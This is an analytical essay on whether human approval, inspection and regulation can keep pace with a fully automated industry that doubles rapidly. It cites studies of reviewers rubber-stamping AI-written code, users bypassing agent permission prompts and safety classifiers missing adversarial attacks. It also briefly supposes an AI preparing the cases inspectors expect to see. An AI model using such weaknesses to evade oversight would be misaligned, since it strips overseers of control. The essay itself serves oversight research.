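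Human sign-off on a new plant protects the people, land and water around it, and lets people decide that there are enough plants already. Sign-off on a hazardous process, such as refining oil, protects workers and neighbours from explosions and leaks. A plant without workers would put fewer people at risk on site, but just as many nearby. Sign-off on product release, the decision that a finished product may leave the plant, protects whoever will use it or stand near it. Sign-off on each machine action, such as opening a valve, protects against an immediate mistake.

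As production grows, some kinds of approval multiply much faster than others. A company could build a million robots from one approved design, so the number of design approvals depends on how often designs change. Approvals for plants and hazardous processes grow with the number of plants. Approvals for machine actions grow with the number of actions, so people would have to give these up first. To a large extent they already have, since FANUC's machining shops run through the night with nobody there.

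### What waiting costs

Suppose that each doubling of an industry requires six approvals, one after another, and each takes three weeks. These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic for large plants, which can wait years for a permit. The approvals add 18 weeks, or about four months. If the machines need twelve months to double the industry, approvals take up a quarter of the 16-month cycle. If better technology cuts the machines' time to two months, approvals take up two-thirds of a six-month cycle.

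In the slower case, a competitor that starts at the same size but requires no approvals would double twice in two years and grow fourfold, while the industry with approvals would grow 2.8-fold. The competitor would end up 41% larger. In the faster case, the competitor would double twelve times over the same two years and grow 4,096-fold, while the industry with approvals would double four times and grow 16-fold, leaving the competitor 256 times as large.

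This exaggerates how much approvals slow growth, because it assumes the whole industry stands still during every review. Existing plants would keep making materials for other projects, and only the materials committed to the waiting plant would sit idle. If approvals work like four extra months of construction, the doubling times are about 14.5 months and four months, instead of 16 and six. The competitor's lead after two years falls to 27% in the slower case and a factor of 64 in the faster one.

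Companies could also apply early, which is easy enough when industry doubles once a year. But when it doubles every two months, a company applying four months ahead would be asking for permission to quadruple in size, and reviewers would have to judge plants whose suppliers didn't exist yet. Running all six reviews at once would reduce the delay to three weeks, but a safety reviewer can't finish checking a process while someone else is still changing its design.

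### What volume costs

Even if paperwork took no time, reviewers could still have too many decisions to think about. If a fixed number of reviewers start with ten minutes per decision, and decisions grow in line with output, five doublings of output would leave them with 32 times as many decisions and 19 seconds for each. After ten doublings, they would have about half a second.

If the reviewers insisted on taking ten minutes, growth would stop compounding. A team that could just keep up with the first doubling could approve only the same amount of new capacity in each later period of equal length. After two years, the industry would be three times its original size if the machines could double it every twelve months without review, and 13 times if they could double it every two months.

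This table gives the industry's size after two years as a multiple of its starting size.

| | Machines need twelve months | Machines need two months |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 4 | 4,096 |
| Six approvals, whole industry waits | 2.8 | 16 |
| Six approvals, other plants keep working | 3.1 | 64 |
| Fixed team, ten minutes per decision | 3 | 13 |

At the faster rate, hiring more people wouldn't keep sign-off on pace with production, because they couldn't be trained in time. A team of 1,000 would have to grow to 32,000 after five doublings, which would take ten months, and learning to judge a chemical process takes years. Full automation would leave plenty of people free to join, and the industry could easily afford to pay them.

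A company might accept that its rival will be 41% bigger in two years, especially if the law protects its own market, though the gap would grow to nearly sixfold after ten years. But I expect almost nobody would voluntarily accept a gap of 64- or 256-fold after two years.

### Evidence from software

AI already writes code much faster than people can check it, so software companies offer the best evidence on what happens to human review. Developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main code.

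In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

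The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many as before without comment. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

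All of this happened in fewer than two doublings. The target probably made it worse. It counted merged changes, so reviewing a change carefully instead of approving it quickly slowed progress towards the target.

The code doesn't seem to have suddenly got worse, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

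*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of their reviews to 37% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the AI's code improved.

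Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, but many individual users turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests, and that 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again at least once. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study found that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder.

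In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these approval requests, for most of its subscribers, with an AI classifier that blocks commands it judges dangerous. Among business customers, people who used the classifier shipped about 25% more pull requests. This is a rough measure of how much skipping human approval raises output, because the most productive developers may also have been the quickest to switch.

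### From code to factories

This evidence applies well to checks that companies run on themselves. An engineer who reviews AI-designed machine parts would face the same growing review queue as a programmer, and the same pressure from managers for output.

The software example carries over less well to permits. A programmer can turn off an approval prompt with one click, but a company that builds a refinery without permission can end up in court. Light review is a reasonable risk for code because developers can reverse most bad changes within minutes, but they can't undo an explosion. A three-week review also adds proportionally much less time to a building that takes months to put up than to code that takes an hour to write.

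The pressure on permits comes through politics instead. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the model behind its radiation limits, so the order affects both what reviewers require and how long they take. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has worked with Microsoft on AI that drafts the engineering and safety reports in licence applications. People still decide whether to grant the licence, but if every applicant could write a long safety report in a day, the backlog would shift to the reviewers, as it did at the software company.

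These changes are small compared with what an industrial explosion would require. An industry that doubled every year would grow 2.8-fold during an 18-month review.

### When approval becomes a formality

Psychologists who study control rooms and cockpits described this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

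Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. Engineers automate a decision because the computer makes it faster and takes more into account than a person could, so the person can't check it as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also pointed out that operators lose the skills they don't use, so they may be least able to take over when something goes wrong. Before taking manual control of a plant, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, which a reviewer with 19 seconds can't do.

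People also tend to trust an automated system over their own observations, which psychologists call automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed only 3%. An official who reads an AI's summary of a new plant could easily miss whatever the summary leaves out.

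Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they probably cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These limitations explain the low overall refusal rate more easily than they explain the decline within a session.

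Safety engineers have used this kind of experience to set limits on how many alarms an operator should get. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former inspector at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites the industry standard for control rooms. Operators should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in normal running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to respond before the problem gets worse.

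Two accidents show what happens beyond those limits. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators routinely ignored alarms at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, or about one every four minutes. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, so each had less than five seconds per alarm.

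Reviewers who started with ten minutes per decision would reach the Australian rate after just over one doubling and the Milford Haven rate after seven. Approvals differ somewhat from alarms, because many alarms are false and a reviewer can delay a decision. But if the delay also holds up production, the reviewer will feel much the same pressure to respond quickly.

### Approvals that add only delay

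Some human sign-off isn't worth keeping. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and people caught only six that it let through. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check added about half a percentage point of protection while interrupting people throughout the day.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* makes the same case about corporate change boards, which are committees outside a software team that approve or reject the team's changes. It cites DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which found that these boards delayed changes without reducing the share that failed. This is a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may be more likely to have such boards. The essay also cites the researcher Ben Green, who examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms. As the essay interprets Green's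 work, much of this oversight is nominal and shifts the blame to whoever clicked "approve".

A useless approval can be worse than none, because other people relax when they think somebody is checking. Still, an approval that catches few mistakes may deter a company from proposing something outrageous, and it leaves a record of who agreed to what. A fair test would be to plant known faults in the queue, as Anthropic did, and drop the approvals that don't catch them. Overseers would have to do this sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that artificial failures make operators distrust the system.

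### Getting more from each human decision

If people approved only the riskiest 1% of decisions, a fixed team could cope with 100 times as many decisions, which is 6.6 doublings. This depends on sorting decisions correctly by risk. At Milford Haven, most of the 2,040 alarms were marked high priority, so the ranking was no help. An automated industry would be more likely to mark too few decisions as risky, because each one marked would slow production. A company could also split one dangerous project into many harmless-looking ones.

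Random sampling avoids the sorting and scales even better. If inspectors thoroughly check 300 decisions chosen at random and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty, whether there were ten thousand decisions or ten million. But sampling is bad at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 would be catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves and visit the plants. Otherwise, an AI could prepare the cases it expected them to see.

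Governments can approve limits in advance and let companies act freely within them. A 2023 European Union law on renewable energy works roughly this way. Governments assess the environmental effects of building in a whole area, and most onshore projects there should then get a decision within a year. For automated industry, a regulator might approve a standard plant with fixed limits on emissions, noise and water use. But limits on each plant don't limit their combined effects. A river that can supply ten plants may not supply a thousand, even if each one obeys its permit.

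Automatic shutdown is the best protection against dangers that develop too fast for people to respond. After investigating Milford Haven, the HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety shouldn't depend on an operator responding to an alarm. Bainbridge went further, arguing that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process.

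The shutdown system has to be independent of whatever it is meant to stop. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for protection that an earlier model got from separate hardware. It also paused so often for minor faults that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Even a perfect shutdown system responds only to dangers that engineers have foreseen, and it can't determine whether a plant should exist.

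AI reviewers could keep up with any volume, and in Anthropic's test they did far better than people. But if a reviewer always misses 11% of dangerous actions, the number it misses doubles each time industry doubles in size. Anthropic's classifier also missed 7% of the attacks designed to fool it, even after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had helped strengthen it.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%, but two that miss the same faults still miss 10%. Research on reviews of scientific papers suggests that AI reviewers may share mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)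 describes a trial at a large AI conference where 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. People could therefore catch some of the faults AI reviewers miss by checking a sample of what the AI approves, instead of approving everything again.

The most promising way to use human approval is to require one decision per expansion. Ten doublings would then need ten decisions, however many machines there were. Suppose expansion paused for three weeks for each decision. After two years, a competitor without approvals would be only 8% larger if the machines took twelve months to double, but about eight times as large if they took two. In three weeks, a thousand full-time reviewers would have around 120,000 hours to inspect sites, run tests and question the designers. Some evidence also suggests that people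 engage more with large decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

Each of these decisions would cover as much new capacity as already existed, so a single bad approval could do enormous harm. Refusing would also become harder as more suppliers, workers and governments came to rely on the next expansion. Reviewers would need to know what had been built since their last decision, because a company with permission to double its capacity might quietly quadruple it.

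## Can anyone tell where industrial capacity is growing?

Outsiders could probably spot most large new factories within a few months after builders cleared the land. They would have much more trouble finding out what the factories made, who directed them and how many smaller plants they had missed. Verification, in which an outside party checks that declared industrial capacity matches what exists, would need inspectors on site as well as satellites. If industry doubled every six months, inspectors might have to check about once a month. If it doubled every two months, even constant monitoring could leave governments too little time to respond.

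### What to count

Industry makes too many different things for anyone to measure its capacity directly, so observers have to count things it needs. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| What to count | How hard it is to hide | How early it signals growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Easy once sold, but there are few makers | Very early |
| Floor space | Very hard | Early, from the day builders clear the land |
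| Metals | Hard at the mine or smelter, easy afterwards | Early, but most metal goes elsewhere |
| Chips | Easy to move, but there are very few makers | Months before the robots work |
| Robot joints | Easy once sold, but there are few makers | Weeks or months before the robots work |
| Electricity | Hard on a public grid, easier with private power | When the plant starts running |
| Robots in service | Easy indoors | Late |

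Machine tools give early warning because an economy that is about to grow quickly has to make machinery first. In Binder's model of the build-up, machinery output doubles within months, while electricity output takes years to double.

Floor space sets a rough upper limit on production. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a mature plant of a million square feet could produce about 90,000 humanoids a year. But a large plant doesn't necessarily have high output, because a new one like Agility Robotics' makes far fewer robots than it has room for.

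Sales of some parts are useless as indicators of robot production because other industries buy so many of them. Making a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, too few to notice in camera sales. Sales of precision gears for robot joints are far more informative, since robots would take a large share of a small supply.

Electricity use can reveal growth that needs no new buildings. If owners started running their plants almost continuously, satellite images would show no new construction, but electricity meters would record higher power use.

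### Official statistics

The most detailed official accounts of US industry are also the slowest to appear, because they rely on a survey conducted every five years and take years to compile. When Binder published his estimates in 2026, the latest detailed input-output tables covered 2017. Similarly, the Department of Commerce's *BEA Releases Most Detailed Look at Economy's Structure* (2007) announced tables that covered 2002. If industry had doubled every year since 2017, by 2026 it would have been 512 times as large as the tables indicated.

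Annual surveys are quicker but less detailed. The Census Bureau's *2017 Economic Census Planned Data Product Releases* scheduled the results of its yearly manufacturing survey for 12 to 16 months after the end of the survey year, which is at least 18 months after the middle of that year. In 18 months, an industry that doubled every year would grow 2.8-fold, and one that doubled every two months would grow 512-fold.

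Governments can collect data faster when they want to. US officials have published monthly data on power plants since 2015, but data centres have no equivalent, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting*. SynMax sells satellite tracking, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap. Still, officials could presumably track large factories monthly too.

Faster surveys would still depend on firms answering honestly. US law also bars the Census Bureau from sharing an individual firm's answers, so inspectors couldn't use the surveys to find a suspicious plant.

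### Looking from above

The sharpest commercial satellite photographs show details about 30 cm across. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, but they cover most land about every five days, often enough to show builders clearing a site or putting on a roof. Clouds block both kinds of image. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and metal reflects it strongly, so it can show a steel frame going up in bad weather, but it is much less useful for identifying equipment.

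Thermal images are good for finding steelworks and cement plants because their furnaces and kilns run very hot. The thermal pixels of the US Landsat satellites are 100 metres wide, and at that scale a hall where robots assemble gearboxes may look no warmer than a warehouse.

Satellites can also measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that forms when fuel burns at high temperatures. Each pixel of the European instrument TROPOMI covers about 20 square kilometres, so the emissions of neighbouring plants blur together. An electric factory that ran on solar power would emit almost no nitrogen dioxide.

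Economists use the brightness of night lights to check official growth figures, especially in countries with unreliable statistics. This would work badly for automated industry because robots don't need lights, and some plants in China already run in the dark.

Factories would find it harder to hide their electricity use. Grid operators know who has asked for a large connection and how much electricity each customer uses. A factory could generate its own power instead. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, lists 59 data-centre projects that plan to do so. It found many of the details in air-quality permits, which often give the model and capacity of each turbine. This method works only where the government requires permits and publishes them.

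Customs records show machine tools, chips and gears crossing borders. Investigators can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, which makes it harder for either country to falsify its figures without the other's help. But these records don't cover goods that are made and used in the same country. China makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots and most of the magnets for their motors, so its robot industry could grow a great deal without much of that growth appearing in customs data.

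### What tracking data centres has taught

The closest working example of this kind of monitoring is Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI is therefore already tracking something that grows about as fast as a fully automated industry might.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they find data centres. They learn about sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, or come across them by chance. For example, they found new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking into a Meta data centre nearby. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

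Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's computing power by counting its cooling units:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using their model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

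They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This may be optimistic, since they adjusted the model using some of the data they tested it on. They also once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building. But a factor of 1.4 is only half a doubling, so if a site's power doubled every year, an error of that size would put the estimate out by six months.

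Sites missing from the database matter more. The researchers estimate that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what they list. They deliberately leave out most data centres that opened before 2024 and concentrate on large ones, which explains part of the gap. But most owners aren't trying to hide their data centres, and any who were would be harder to find.

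The researchers know roughly how much they are missing only because they have a separate estimate of the number of chips sold. Anyone tracking factories would need a similar check, such as comparing the number of precision gears sold with the number that known robot plants could use.

In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI show how they date each step in the growth of a site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 a crane stood over one building and no vapour was visible above its cooling towers, so they judged that it wasn't fully operational. By May the fans were turning and there were cars outside, so they counted the building as running. They estimate that the whole site grew from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 in August 2026, which is two doublings in 14 months. Full automation would remove some of these clues, such as workers' cars.

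Solar farms are easier to find because panels have to face the sky. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Lucas Kruitwagen and colleagues used machine learning on satellite images to locate 68,661 solar plants. They estimated the world's solar capacity at 423 gigawatts, plus or minus about 18%. That is accurate enough to detect a single doubling, but the estimate was for the end of 2018, nearly three years before the paper came out.

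### What no image can show

Epoch AI can estimate a data centre's computing power from its cooling because nearly every data centre uses its electricity for the same purpose. Aluminium smelters are similar, since each tonne of metal takes a fairly predictable amount of power. Most factories are harder to assess from outside because the same steel shed could hold a production line for dishwashers or military drones, and the owner could switch from one to the other without changing the exterior.

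Satellites also can't show where a plant's products go. If its robots go to hospitals, industry stays the same size, but if they build more robot plants, growth compounds. An observer might have to follow the plant's trucks for months to learn where the robots go.

Images don't show who decides what gets built, which is the most important question for human control. A plant run by people looks just like one where an AI makes the decisions. Even with data centres, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which company is using the computers. An image also wouldn't show a software update that made every robot in the building work twice as fast.

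### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with some of these problems for decades. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold at each site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checks whether the material that went into a plant matches what came out plus what is still there. Its inspectors take measurements, examine records and put seals on containers.

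The IAEA bases its targets on how long it would take to make a bomb. It measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, or 8 kg for plutonium. It estimates that making bomb parts would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months from used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

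The IAEA set its timeliness goals, the targets for how soon it should detect missing material, to match these estimates only loosely. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) lists goals of one month for weapons-ready material, three months for used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran objected that a month is too long if a country can finish the weapon parts in 10 days, and that limited resources and resistance from governments kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. He also argued that even perfectly timed detection would leave too little time for diplomacy.

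Measurement errors are also a problem, and larger plants can lose track of more material. Cochran says a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel typically can't account for 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium. A small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, could lose track of 4 to 8 kg a year, up to one significant quantity. With the same percentage error, a plant ten times as large could lose track of that much in about a month.

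Operators can also understate a plant's capacity. In 2005 the IAEA couldn't verify the true capacity of a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium. The operator could feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit. Factory owners could similarly run an undeclared night shift.

Inspectors know even less when they can't enter a site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops where it makes and assembles centrifuges since February 2021, and that the agency can't say how many centrifuges Iran now has. This is the closest parallel to robots building robots, because the inspectors lost track of the machines that make the dangerous product. They could still buy satellite images, which showed regular traffic outside a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what was inside.

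Governments have also hidden whole programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it close to sites they had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Small centrifuge plants are particularly easy to conceal. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant able to make a significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium a year could fit into 500 square metres and run on less than 100 kilowatts.

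### Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemical inspections are a better model for ordinary factories because they cover a large industry that is mostly harmless. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to list any site that made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. The limit falls to 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because such chemicals are closer to those needed for a weapon. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons such as petrol are exempt.

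Thresholds like these keep the work manageable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 200 inspections of civilian industry in each of 2024 and 2025. The UK authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The reporting is slow, though. Governments have until 90 days after the end of each year to declare what their plants made. OPCW (2026) records that 72 of them met the deadline for 2025, including six with nothing to declare. Production that began in January might therefore go undeclared for 15 months. An industry that doubled every six months would grow almost sixfold in that time.

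### What would carry over to factories

Nuclear inspectors look for a few rare materials, and traces of enriched uranium on a wall can expose a plant. But factories that build factories use steel, copper, motors and electricity, like almost every other business. An inspector who found a hall full of robot arms would have no physical test for whether their purpose was acceptable.

If an agreement limited how much industrial capacity a country had, rather than what the capacity was for, inspectors would need to count machines and measure power, which is far easier than judging intentions. Such a limit would be crude, because it would treat a plant making wheelchairs the same as one making weapons.

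Size thresholds would also carry over. If owners had to declare every plant that used more than 10 megawatts, inspectors could ignore bakeries and repair shops, but someone could split a large plant into twenty small ones to avoid declaring it. Chemical inspectors face this problem too, but it would be worse for industry as a whole, since many small plants can together do the work of a large one.

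Early notice of construction would help inspectors a great deal. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière, so inspectors who visited once a year could miss the entire construction of a plant like that. The IAEA requires early notice for nuclear facilities. Governments must now send design information as soon as they decide to build one, whereas the original rule required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

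Staffing would be the hardest part of the IAEA's inspection system to copy. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites with a core of about 275 inspectors. The US alone has nearly 300,000 manufacturing plants, and covering them all with the same number of inspectors per site would take more than 60,000 inspectors. This is another strong reason for a size threshold. AI and drones could do some of the routine checking, provided the inspectors controlled them.

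### How often inspectors would have to look

If governments froze their declared industry at its present size and someone kept a hidden industry 1% as large, the hidden industry would have to grow 100-fold to catch up. That takes 6.64 doublings, or 40 months if it doubles every six months and about 13 months if it doubles every two months.

| Hidden industry at the start, as a share of declared industry | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months | Doubles every two months |
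|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 1% | 80 months | 40 months | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 120 months | 60 months | 20 months |

Better inspection at the start delays a cheat for only a limited time. If inspectors could find everything larger than 0.1% instead of 1%, a cheat would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size.

Hiding 1% would be difficult for a large country. In the US, 1% of manufacturing's physical capital is about $54 billion, more than eight times the estimated cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The owner could spread it over hundreds of ordinary buildings, but a hidden industry would still need power, ore and machine tools. If it bought them from declared suppliers, the purchases might reveal it. If it made everything itself, it would probably grow more slowly than a complete economy. The times in the table are therefore close to a worst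 case. The two-month column also assumes technology that nobody has built.

Hidden capacity is more likely to be inside declared plants. If inspectors could measure each plant's capacity only to within 10%, owners could conceal far more than 1% without building anything in secret.

How often inspectors must look depends on how large a hidden industry has to be before they can notice it and how large it can get before it is dangerous. If these sizes are d and f, and the industry doubles every T months, it takes T × log₂(f/d) months to grow from d to f. Finding the industry, confirming what it is and stopping it must all happen in that time.

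Suppose inspectors can detect a hidden industry once it reaches 5% of the size of the declared one, and governments want to stop it before it reaches 25%. The hidden industry would double about 2.3 times between those two points. Suppose also that confirming the finding and acting on it take nine months, and that each check has a 50% chance of detecting the industry. Five checks would then give a 97% chance of finding it.

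| Doubling time | Time to grow from 5% to 25% | Time left for looking | How often to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 28 months | 19 months | Every four months or so |
| Six months | 14 months | 5 months | Every month |
| Two months | 5 months | None | No schedule is fast enough |

These inputs are invented, but allowing nine months to confirm and act is hardly pessimistic, since Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for more than five years. In the two-month case, more inspections wouldn't help unless governments could also respond within weeks.

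The calculation also assumes that each look has an independent chance of detecting a plant. If a plant is inside a mountain, the fifth satellite photograph will probably miss it for the same reason as the first. Using five different methods, such as images, power data, customs records, parts sales and a visit, would be much more likely to detect it than taking five photographs.

### Registering robots and tracking their parts

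Governments could make industry easier to count, and leave inspectors less to search for, by registering robots the way they register vehicles. Makers would give every robot a serial number, and owners would report buying, selling or scrapping one. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the robots at each plant, but the registry wouldn't help them find undeclared plants.

Tamper-evident meters have seals or electronic signatures that show whether someone has interfered with them. They could record how much electricity a plant uses without revealing what it makes. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, so inspectors already use seals on a large scale. An owner might bypass the meter with a private generator, so inspectors would need to check the wiring and compare the readings with other evidence, such as the heat coming off the building.

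Component tracking would apply nuclear-style accounting to parts that are hard to make. Inspectors would check that

gears made = gears in new robots + spare gears sold + increase in stocks

The world now makes enough planetary gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of them, somebody might have enough for 5,000 unrecorded robots. If production grew twentyfold, the missing 1% would be enough for 100,000. Records would have to become more accurate as the industry grew, as they would at Cochran's larger plutonium plant. Engineers could also design robots to use parts that nobody tracked, or a hidden industry could learn to make its own gears.

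Chips are the most promising part to track because few companies can make advanced ones. But they are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, and the number of chips in a robot is a poor measure of how much physical work it does.

Companies would have good reasons to object, since hourly power readings could help a competitor work out a plant's output and a list of parts could reveal a design before launch. Six countries partly solved a similar problem for nuclear inspections in the early 1980s, when they agreed on rules for visiting centrifuge halls that kept an element of surprise while limiting what inspectors could learn about the machines. Cochran notes that the rules ran into technical difficulties at particular plants, so a similar compromise for factories would probably take a lot of detailed negotiation.

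Cost is a weaker objection for large plants, which already meter their electricity and keep records of what they buy. Small firms would find the paperwork much harder, which is another reason for a threshold.

The strongest objection is that governments could use these systems to watch ordinary people and businesses. A full registry would show where every household robot was, and officials could use factory data to punish political opponents or help favoured companies. Leaving out small owners and reporting only totals would reduce this danger. But both measures would also make cheating easier to hide, so a government would have to choose how much cheating to tolerate in return for privacy.

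People who work in a secret programme can tell inspectors things that meters don't record. In January 2026, inspectors visited a military base in the Aleppo area of Syria to assess undeclared containers and 75 cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. OPCW (2026) reports that they learned of these by interviewing chemical weapons experts who had worked for Syria's former national authority. A fully automated plant would have no workers to interview, so inspectors would have to rely on the AI's records, which whoever ran the plant might be able to change.

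## Can a government steer or slow industry that doubles within a year?

A government could probably slow an industry that doubled every year, but only if it had the legal powers and staff before the fast growth began. New laws usually take years to pass and more to take effect. Presidents and governors can order a stop to construction or power connections within days, but these orders tend to leave gaps and don't settle what industry should build instead. If industry doubled every two months, any limits not already in force would come too late.

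### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An industry that doubled every year would grow about a hundredfold between April 2021 and December 2027. It would grow 2.5-fold during the 16-month postponement alone.

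The postponement came long after politicians had voted for the act. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the act.

Legislatures can move faster on narrow questions. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law eight months later, though postponing duties is much easier than designing them. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would grow 1.6-fold, which lawmakers could probably cope with, but one that doubled every two months would grow 16-fold.

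### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to audit the data centres waiting to join the state's main power grid, and to connect no more until the audit was finished. ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more the same day, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. More than 1,800 projects were in the queue, about 90% of them data centres. Their requests totalled 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, though many of the projects would never have been built. About 300 large data centres could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

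The pause got companies to disclose far more information. Only 28 of 377 firms had answered an earlier state survey about water and power (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Once companies had to answer to get electricity, 93% of 465 projects replied (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Companies also had to disclose who owned and controlled each project (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026), which satellite images could not have shown.

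National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not reach about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or projects that generated all their own power. A company could therefore avoid the pause by installing gas turbines on its own site. The exemption for self-powered projects would matter more for an automated industry, which would build power plants as it grew.

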